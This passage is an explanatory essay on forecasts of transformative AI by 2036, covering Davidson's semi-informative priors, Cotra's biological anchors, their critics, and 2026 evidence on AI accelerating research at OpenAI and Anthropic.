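Davidson estimated p from the history of other difficult projects. He thought the most relevant comparison was with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. The 11 successful examples he listed took a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, his conservative estimate from this comparison was 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. His optimistic estimate was 1/50.

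He also used data on notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about one in 170 each year. These data were the best he had, but proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI.

Davidson also reasoned that if his method gave every potentially transformative technology a high chance, it would predict too many revolutions at once. He supposed that scientists and engineers in 2020 were trying to build ten such technologies, and that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, would arrive in the next ten years. From this he derived an upper limit of 1/100. His argument is a more systematic version of Karnofsky's comparison with stem-cell meat and cancer drugs.

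Davidson preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, but he considered all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more. A difference that large can determine whether the result supports Karnofsky's figure of at least ten percent, since changing p from 1/300 by a factor of three in either direction gives a probability between 2% and 11% in 2016.

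*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, misstates Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from a first-trial probability of 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would have given about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

### From four percent to eight

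Counting each year as one trial gives 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when the field was much larger. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. On this view, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

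A fast-growing field gets through more of these trials in a year. Davidson's projections assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036, compared with an average of about 4% for American research and development over the previous 80 years. To simplify his method, suppose that AI's total researcher-years had always grown by 11% a year and that 4% is normal for a research field. One year of AI research then contains as many trials as about 2.7 ordinary years, so the 64 years up to 2020 count as 170 ordinary years and the next 16 as 43. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for an ordinary year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 43/(170 + 43 + 299), or about 8%.

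Computation raises the figure further, because developers were using rapidly increasing amounts of it. Davidson assumed that its price would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and that spending on it would rise to $1 billion. He also gave half the weight to starting the count around 2000, when someone with $1 billion could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain. Anyone who thinks AGI was impossible without that much computing power shouldn't treat the failures of the 1960s as evidence that it is hard. These were his results for 2036:

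| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation for the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

In his central case, Davidson combined the approaches by giving a weight of 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never be developed. A simple weighted average of the central column is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 8%. His full calculation also put some weight on a later start and shifted weight towards the versions that had given the lack of AGI by 2020 a higher probability, but the result was still about 8%.

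For his low estimate of 1%, he used a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, ignored computation, and gave a 20% weight to AGI never being developed. For his high estimate of 18%, he used 1/100, relied mostly on researchers and computation, and put most of the weight on a start in 2000. He set all the weights by intuition, so the range shows how much the answer depends on assumptions he found plausible, not a statistical margin of error.

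Karnofsky's 10% falls inside the range, a little above the middle estimate. He had chosen his number first, and Davidson knew what it was, so the agreement is unsurprising. But Davidson's method could have produced a far lower answer. In 2021, Karnofsky took the report to mean that the burden of proof for his forecasts was not enormous.

### Is AI research like a series of trials?

The model's least realistic assumption is that every trial has the same chance of success. Someone in 1956 had practically no chance of building AGI within a year, because she lacked the computers, the data and most of the necessary ideas. Inventors usually need several things in place before they can succeed, and after that success may come quickly. A model with a constant chance can't represent this.

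Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic, but argued that it made little difference to his results. He tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After about 50 years, the chance was somewhat higher than in his main model, but less than twice as high. The two kinds of model give fairly similar results because neither specifies how many steps remain, so for all the person in isolation knows, researchers could be on the last one.

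He didn't regard this as conclusive, since he had tried only a few such models. A factor of two is also large here, because it is roughly the difference between 5% and 10%.

An earlier starting date lowers the estimate only modestly if ancient years count for less than modern ones. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the entire period before 1956 was worth only 139 to 220 modern years, and the central estimate fell from 4.2% to about 3%. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since ancient times. If each year since 5000 BC counts as a full trial, the chance by 2036 drops to about 0.2%, but this gives ancient years too much weight because societies then made very little technological progress in a year.

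Critics could also object that the method ignores what AI can do and how quickly it is improving, which is the most useful evidence. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses. He thought it made the model too optimistic about the next few years, because the person in isolation doesn't know that the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. Epoch AI likewise noted that the method makes little sense when people can tell how much of the work is finished. Davidson answered that he was calculating a starting point, which people should adjust for whatever else they know, such as the estimate in the funder's biological anchors report of how much computation transformative AI would need.

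### Why AGI is the stricter test

Davidson's 8% is a probability for AGI, which by his definition must also cost no more than a human doing the same work. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is easier to meet, since a system that excelled at research but was useless at law, teaching and management could pass the science test. An AGI that met Davidson's cost requirement would probably pass the jobs test, so the chance of transformative AI by 2036 should be at least about as high as the chance of AGI.

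It is hard to say how much higher. Davidson acknowledged that his method is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI, because it relies on broad comparisons with "ambitious" or "high-impact" technologies. Someone using the method to forecast transformative AI might choose the same first-trial probability and get the same 8%.

Karnofsky's forecast also covered four more years than Davidson's. In the model that counts calendar years, the chance estimated from 2016 is always 1.25 times the chance estimated from 2020. If the same were true of Davidson's combined estimate, his 8% would become 10%. This is only approximate, because the number of researchers and the amount of computation didn't grow at a steady rate, and someone in 2016 would have had to guess how fast they would grow up to 2036.

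The calendar-year model gives a more cautious starting point of 5.3%. Someone who started there in 2016 would have reached 10% if she thought Karnofsky's other evidence was twice as likely to appear if AGI was less than 20 years away as if it wasn't. That evidence included the rapid progress of deep learning and his advisors' failure to find a clear obstacle. Someone who started from 1.9%, the result for a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, would have had to think it almost six times as likely. A factor of two seems reasonable for such evidence, but a factor of six seems high for a list of problems that only a few people had seen.

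## How did the funder's later research revise the probability for 2036?

Karnofsky treated his 2016 figure as provisional, and refining it took years. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he recalled that he and his colleagues had first talked to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state their arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute them. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore wrote long technical reports and asked outside experts to review most of them.

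The funder's report that later forecasters used most was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there. Cotra estimated how much computation training a transformative AI system would take, and when somebody could afford it. She gave a probability for 2036 specifically to evaluate Karnofsky's claim. Tom Davidson used the same year in his 2021 report on semi-informative priors, Karnofsky returned to that date later in 2021, and Cotra gave a new figure for 2036 in 2022.

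| Author | Event | Chance by 2036 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI that passes any of his three tests | at least 10% | not given |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that could raise world economic growth roughly tenfold | about 15% | about 2050 |
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 8% | after 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that automates science and technology, or comes close | more than 10% | about 2060 |
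| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, possibly by automating AI research first | about 35% | about 2040 |

Cotra later quoted the 15% figure for her 2020 work. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical review of his forecasts, gives 18% for her best-guess settings, 2% for her conservative settings and 45% for her aggressive ones. Karnofsky's 10% was therefore well inside the range she found plausible, though that range was wide enough to include 3% as well.

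Karnofsky's 2021 figure is also a lower bound, and he didn't calculate it from the other estimates. He read the expert surveys as implying about 20% by 2036 and Cotra's report as implying more than 10%. He acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported a claim like "at least a 10% chance by 2036".

These estimates are not independent. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called Cotra's method the biggest input into his timelines that didn't depend on trusting other people. Her report grew out of discussions with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and Amodei was one of the friends whose judgement Karnofsky had relied on in 2016. But she stressed that the conclusions were her own, and her report made the reasoning public, so a reader who disagreed with an assumption could change it and recalculate the date.

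### How much computation does a brain perform?

Cotra needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, but the estimates available in 2015 differed by many orders of magnitude. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith tried to narrow the range in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He used four methods, according to Open Philanthropy's reading list.

One method estimates the brain's computation from the activity of its synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second.

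Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the nervous system that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, and considered how much information neurons can pass to one another. His remaining method uses the brain's energy use to set an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and the laws of physics set a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, so the brain can't perform more operations per second than that if each one erases at least one bit.

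He concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do. He saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

This estimate is for running a brain-like system, and training one takes far more computation. In his forecasts, Moravec had considered only how much computation a brain performs. In 1988 he predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecasting project. Cotra instead asked how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a brain.

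### From a brain to a training run

Cotra took 10^15 operations a second as her central estimate for the brain, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many because people's designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She then estimated how many parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, the model would have. The networks of 2020 performed a fairly consistent number of operations per parameter, which implied about 3 × 10^14 parameters for her model, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had 1.75 × 10^11.

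Her next input was the training horizon, which is how much experience the model needs before it gets one useful learning signal. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right. A model that learns to run a company might have to wait a year to find out whether a decision was good. Her formula multiplies three quantities:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per learning signal × number of signals.

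She estimated the number of signals from how much more data larger models had needed. For a model of this size, the figure that fits her results is about 3 × 10^13. With a horizon of 32 seconds, training takes 10^16 × 32 × (3 × 10^13), or about 10^31 operations. With a horizon of one year, it takes about 10^37. (Her own median for the one-year case is 10^38. She combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying central values.)

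Cotra called the training horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models with short horizons could do much valuable work, such as answering customer service calls, where a good reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. But a transformative system might also need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and training it to do so might require months of practice on each new skill before it got feedback.

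A real system would probably learn some things over seconds and others over years, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%, which means training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

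### Six anchors

Cotra used short, medium and long horizons as three separate anchors, added three more based on other biological quantities, and weighted all six by how plausible she found each.

| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like model gets a signal about every 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
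| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like model gets a signal about every 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like model gets a signal about once a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more than evolution did | not estimated | 10% |

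For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 10^15 operations a second by a billion seconds to get 10^24 operations. She raised this a thousandfold because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes.

The evolution anchor depends mostly on nematodes. Cotra estimated that about 10^21 are alive at any time, each performing about 10,000 operations a second, for a total of about 10^25 operations a second. That matches or exceeds the total for all human brains, and nematode-like animals have existed for far longer than humans. She multiplied 10^25 by the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons to get 10^41 operations. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective misstates the evolution figure as 10^45 and counts five anchors instead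 of six.

Cotra also ruled out very low requirements. AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million to train. She reasoned that some company would already have built transformative AI if a few times as much had been enough. Ruling them out removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and 10% under the short-horizon one. It also raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to the 10^28 in the table.

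The weights are judgements, much like Karnofsky's original 10%. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the amount of computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but she could see how someone else might put it at one in three. If none of the anchors was enough, she assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

### When could somebody afford it?

The anchors are estimates of how much computation training would have taken with the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected that computing would get cheaper, better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and developers would spend more. Epoch AI describes this approach as treating computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

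The short-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this number would double every two and a half years, reaching about 8 × 10^18 in 2036. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and that cost to double every two years, up to a limit, reaching about $45 billion in 2036. A developer could then buy about 4 × 10^29 operations. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve this anchor's requirement every three years, reducing it from 10^31 operations to about 2.5 × 10^29 by 2036.

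On her assumptions, the median short-horizon system becomes affordable just before the end of 2036, so if this anchor is right, the chance of transformative AI by then is roughly 50%. The anchor has a weight of 20%, so it contributes about 10 percentage points, more than half of her 18% total. A reader who thinks short horizons can't work would have to remove most of those 10 points, and would end up below Karnofsky's 10% minimum.

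The calculation also leaves out wars, regulation and anything else that might stop a developer from training a system it could afford.

### Why Cotra changed her mind in 2022

Two years later Cotra put the chance by 2036 at about 35%, up from 15%, which triples the odds. She was therefore treating what she had learned since 2020 as three times likelier if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

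The change she considered most important was that the first transformative system would not have to do as much. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. For example, if people were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI that made their field ten times as productive would cut the remaining work to about one year.

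This also made short training horizons more plausible. A system that writes AI software can practise on code, where tests quickly show whether a program works, and it doesn't have to learn new skills as quickly as a person does. Cotra added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second instead of 32.

She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rates in the example above, a tenfold correction moves the dates two to three years earlier. Meanwhile, deep learning had kept improving as developers scaled it up, and AI systems had done better than forecasters expected on some tests, including one of competition mathematics.

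Some of what she had learned suggested that transformative AI would arrive later. Researchers at DeepMind had found that large models need more data than she had assumed, and she was surprised that companies had launched so few useful products based on language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, which largely removed her second reason for caution.

Cotra expected to keep revising her forecast, and she described biases that could push it in either direction. She might be changing it too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier report look unreasonable. But most of the people around her expected transformative AI soon. They often told her that her timelines were too long and rarely that they were too short, although she thought most economists and AI researchers would have called them too short. Karnofsky had worried about an echo chamber in 2016, and the problem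 remained six years later.

Part of the increase from 15% to 35% came from using a less demanding definition of transformative AI, so it overstates how much faster Cotra thought AI was progressing. But Karnofsky's definition had always included AI that transforms the world through a narrow set of abilities, so the 2022 figure probably matches his original claim more closely.

### AI that speeds up AI research

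In Cotra's 2020 report, trends continue at their assumed rates regardless of what AI can do. This is unrealistic if AI starts to do useful research, because better AI should speed up the trends that produce it. Davidson added this effect in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). According to Open Philanthropy's reading list, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them.

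Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value. In his central case, training AI to do all of them would take about 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms, and training AI to do a fifth of them would take one ten-thousandth as many. At the old rates of progress, developers would need many years to cross that gap. But AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work is worth trillions of dollars a year, so investors would pay for larger training runs. It could also do some of the research on chips and algorithms. With both effects included, crossing the gap would take about three years.

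Most of the acceleration comes late, when AI can do nearly everything, because until then the work left to people limits the pace. In a simplified example, if AI does a fifth of the work in a research project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project finishes 1.25 times as fast. If AI does half the work, the project finishes twice as fast, and if AI does nine-tenths, it finishes ten times as fast.

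After that, each improvement in software can speed up the next. Davidson assumed that doubling the input to software research would make algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. If AI does all the research, the same computers can then do 2.4 times as much of it.

Adding these effects to Cotra's framework moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Like the jobs test, Davidson's definition depends on what AI could do, though he also required that organisations could profitably adopt it within a year if they made it a priority. His model doesn't include delays in adoption, so if laboratories took several years to start using new AI systems, AI would speed up research less than he calculated.

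### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Alexander wrote his retrospective six years after Cotra's report. He thought she had been right about the claims that had seemed most doubtful at the time. AI had improved mainly because developers used far more computation, and companies had increased their spending roughly as she predicted. But he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible for AGI, and he wanted to know which of her inputs had produced it.

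He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox found that it had grown about 10.7-fold a year.

Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that these would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Training compute also grew faster than expected, by 3.6 times a year instead of about 2.8, partly because developers let their training runs go on for longer. (It is a coincidence that 3.6 is both the expected growth in effective compute and the actual growth in training compute.)

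A threefold difference in yearly growth can move the projected date by about a decade. Suppose transformative AI needs 10^12 times as much effective compute as the largest system of 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, it reaches that level in about 22 years, around 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it takes about 12 years, until around 2032. Correcting only Cotra's forecast for algorithms would give 13 years, and correcting only her forecast for training compute would give 18.

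Cotra had warned readers that algorithms were the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared programs that label photographs. They found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 network had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. That adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall, so her estimate would have been well below 3.0 even without it. Alexander's explanation is that there is less room for improvement in matching an old result on an easy task than in advancing the most capable systems.

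The same two growth rates can be applied to each anchor. Starting from the 10^23 operations that Alexander gives for GPT-3 in 2020, effective compute would reach the medians in these years:

| Anchor | Weight | Growing 3.6 times a year | Growing 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
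| Long horizon | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

If effective compute passes an anchor's median before 2036, that anchor gives at least a 50% chance of transformative AI by then. At the slower growth rate, effective compute passes the medians of two anchors with a combined weight of 25% by that date, so the overall chance is at least 12.5%. At the faster rate, it passes the medians of five anchors with a combined weight of 80%, so the chance is at least 40%. Correcting the growth rates without changing Cotra's weights therefore raises the probability above Karnofsky's 10% floor.

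However, the faster rate may not last until 2036. If the cost of the largest training run grows 2.5 times a year, it rises from $100 million to almost $1 trillion in ten years. Cotra's model assumed that spending growth would slow for this reason, which helps explain why her median was around 2050 rather than 2042.

Alexander also wrote that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model brings AGI forward to 2030, but the new growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040, in the online version of the model, to late 2034. Crox got to about 2030 by also assuming that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which reduced the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. The result depends heavily on that percentage, which Crox admitted was hard to establish.

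Comparing Cotra's 2050s median with today's AGI forecasts is also a little unfair. She was forecasting AI that could raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year, enough to double the economy in about four years. Someone can expect AGI in the early 2030s and still think such growth will take much longer.

One of Alexander's arguments confuses two kinds of horizon. He says the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that they can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a system waits for feedback during training. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do programming tasks that take people several hours, that is evidence that short training horizons can produce more capable systems than she feared.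 In any case, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would not reach the short-horizon median until about 2028.

### Yudkowsky's and Nostalgebraist's objections

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the trend of chips holding more and more transistors, which makes computing cheaper. If the trend continues long enough, developers can afford even the amount of computing that the evolution anchor calls for, so the biological detail hardly matters.

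So far Moore's law has mattered less than this objection suggests. If computing has become cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed, falling prices account for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute since 2020, measured on a logarithmic scale. Higher spending and longer training runs account for the rest. But neither can grow this fast indefinitely, so the objection will become stronger if transformative AI doesn't arrive until the 2040s.

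Nostalgebraist also complained, in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks this was the most important point. Nostalgebraist had understood that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, but had focused on the wrong one.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a related criticism in 2022. He thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had given wide ranges for the amount of computation needed but single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Using ranges for these rates too would have put more probability on early dates, including those before 2036.

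Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He saw no reason why AI should need about as much computation as a brain or evolution had used, since machines and animals work so differently. He also expected researchers to discover a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of extra effort on the designs of 1850 would have produced an aeroplane. Alexander explained in an earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), that Yudkowsky thought new methods would on balance bring AI sooner.

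By 2026 no such break had occurred, in Alexander's view. The largest change was reasoning models, which arrived around 2024, and he didn't think they were the kind of shift Yudkowsky had meant. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right about this. Deep learning has so far progressed faster than Cotra expected, but that doesn't guarantee it will reach AGI, so it is too early to be sure.

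Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticisms addressed assumptions Cotra hadn't made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the critics' points about the method's weaknesses but still found it useful for setting limits on timelines. Cotra had estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI with methods like those of 2020, assuming those methods improved at a steady rate. If researchers find a much better method, transformative AI will arrive earlier.

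On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to raise the probability for 2036, so it doesn't count against a claim of "at least 10%". The more serious objection to Karnofsky's floor is that every anchor might be too low, because a transformative system needs something that more computation of this kind can't supply. Cotra gave that possibility a weight of about 10%. Raising that weight to 50%, and reducing the others in proportion, would lower her probability for 2036 from 18% to 10%.

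## Has transformative AI arrived by the end of 2026?

Karnofsky wrote his detailed definition partly to help people judge later whether transformative AI had arrived. In December 2026, a little past the halfway point of the twenty-year window, it very probably hasn't. AI clearly can't do most of the world's jobs, and the world economy isn't growing faster than before. The results are less clear for the science test and the wage part of the jobs test. Much of the evidence on them comes from AI companies measuring their own work, and nobody has measured some of the quantities that matter most.

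### Can AI do research without human scientists?

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to agents, models that work through a task using tools such as a code editor. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than the research staff worked, but by mid-August the staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

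eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full workday to the count.

OpenAI's data on human interventions are more useful for the science test. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once in over half of the cases. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided what to scale up. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded.

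In the same month, Anthropic published a different measure. It estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

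Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another possibility was that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

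METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or one big research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7, and Anthropic without AI would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

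Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster.

METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), although Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and so might have had reason to exaggerate. METR's own team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

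### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR measured. Those using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. The numbers came from informal Slack polls, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI.

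Even if they were right, the pace of research could still have only doubled. Suppose 55% of the work needed to improve a model goes 12 times as fast with AI, and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, goes no faster. The work as a whole then takes about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5). At Anthropic, for example, The Decoder reported that human review of AI-written code had become the new bottleneck.

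The same problem affects counts of computer code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive under every economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed. The size of the gain depends heavily on whether eight times as much code contains close to eight times as many useful ideas.

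Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic didn't believe it had reached the threshold, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

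Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the documentation is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

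METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, which would mean Anthropic was late. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the investigation, also thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

AI could cross this threshold without passing Karnofsky's science test. A company can double its pace by giving human researchers better assistants, but the test requires AI that could do the research without them. METR's interviews suggested that most of the speed-up came from assistance. As METR's staff understood it, AI could not yet contribute anything major to the core of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could soon change.

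### Mathematics and the laboratory sciences

AI research is also an unusual kind of science. Its experiments run on computers, the results often arrive as numbers within hours, and the people doing the work are experts in the tool they are using. Karnofsky's test is about AI developing "another technology", so even AI that could design its own successor would pass only if it could also develop something else that transformed the world, such as a new source of energy. (If the successor itself transformed the world, that would count under the direct test.)

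Mathematics offers the most impressive results outside AI research. Rodriguez mentions a problem, open for 87 years, that AI helped settle in 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unpublished model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check rules out logical errors, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is worth having. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and mathematicians will need a long time to read them all.

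The evidence is weaker in laboratory sciences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries in 2025 as short. Laboratory work supported hypotheses from Google's AI Co-Scientist in three areas of biomedicine. A peer-reviewed workshop accepted a paper written entirely by AI, but workshops have lower standards than the conferences they accompany.

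Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, like OpenAI's data, the experiment suggests that agents are much better at carrying out a plan than at deciding what is worth doing and recognising whether they have done it.

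On the public evidence, AI has therefore not met the science test. The test concerns what AI could do, so companies' choice to keep people in charge doesn't by itself show that the test is unmet. But the agents also needed help when researchers wanted them to finish a task, and METR, which had data on unreleased models, saw no sign of AI doing the most important work alone. An AI system that could do all of a scientist's work might exist inside a company without outsiders knowing, though METR's account makes that unlikely as of October.

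### Can AI do the office work of 2016?

The usual measure of how much work AI can do alone is METR's task time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In METR's older data, horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year.

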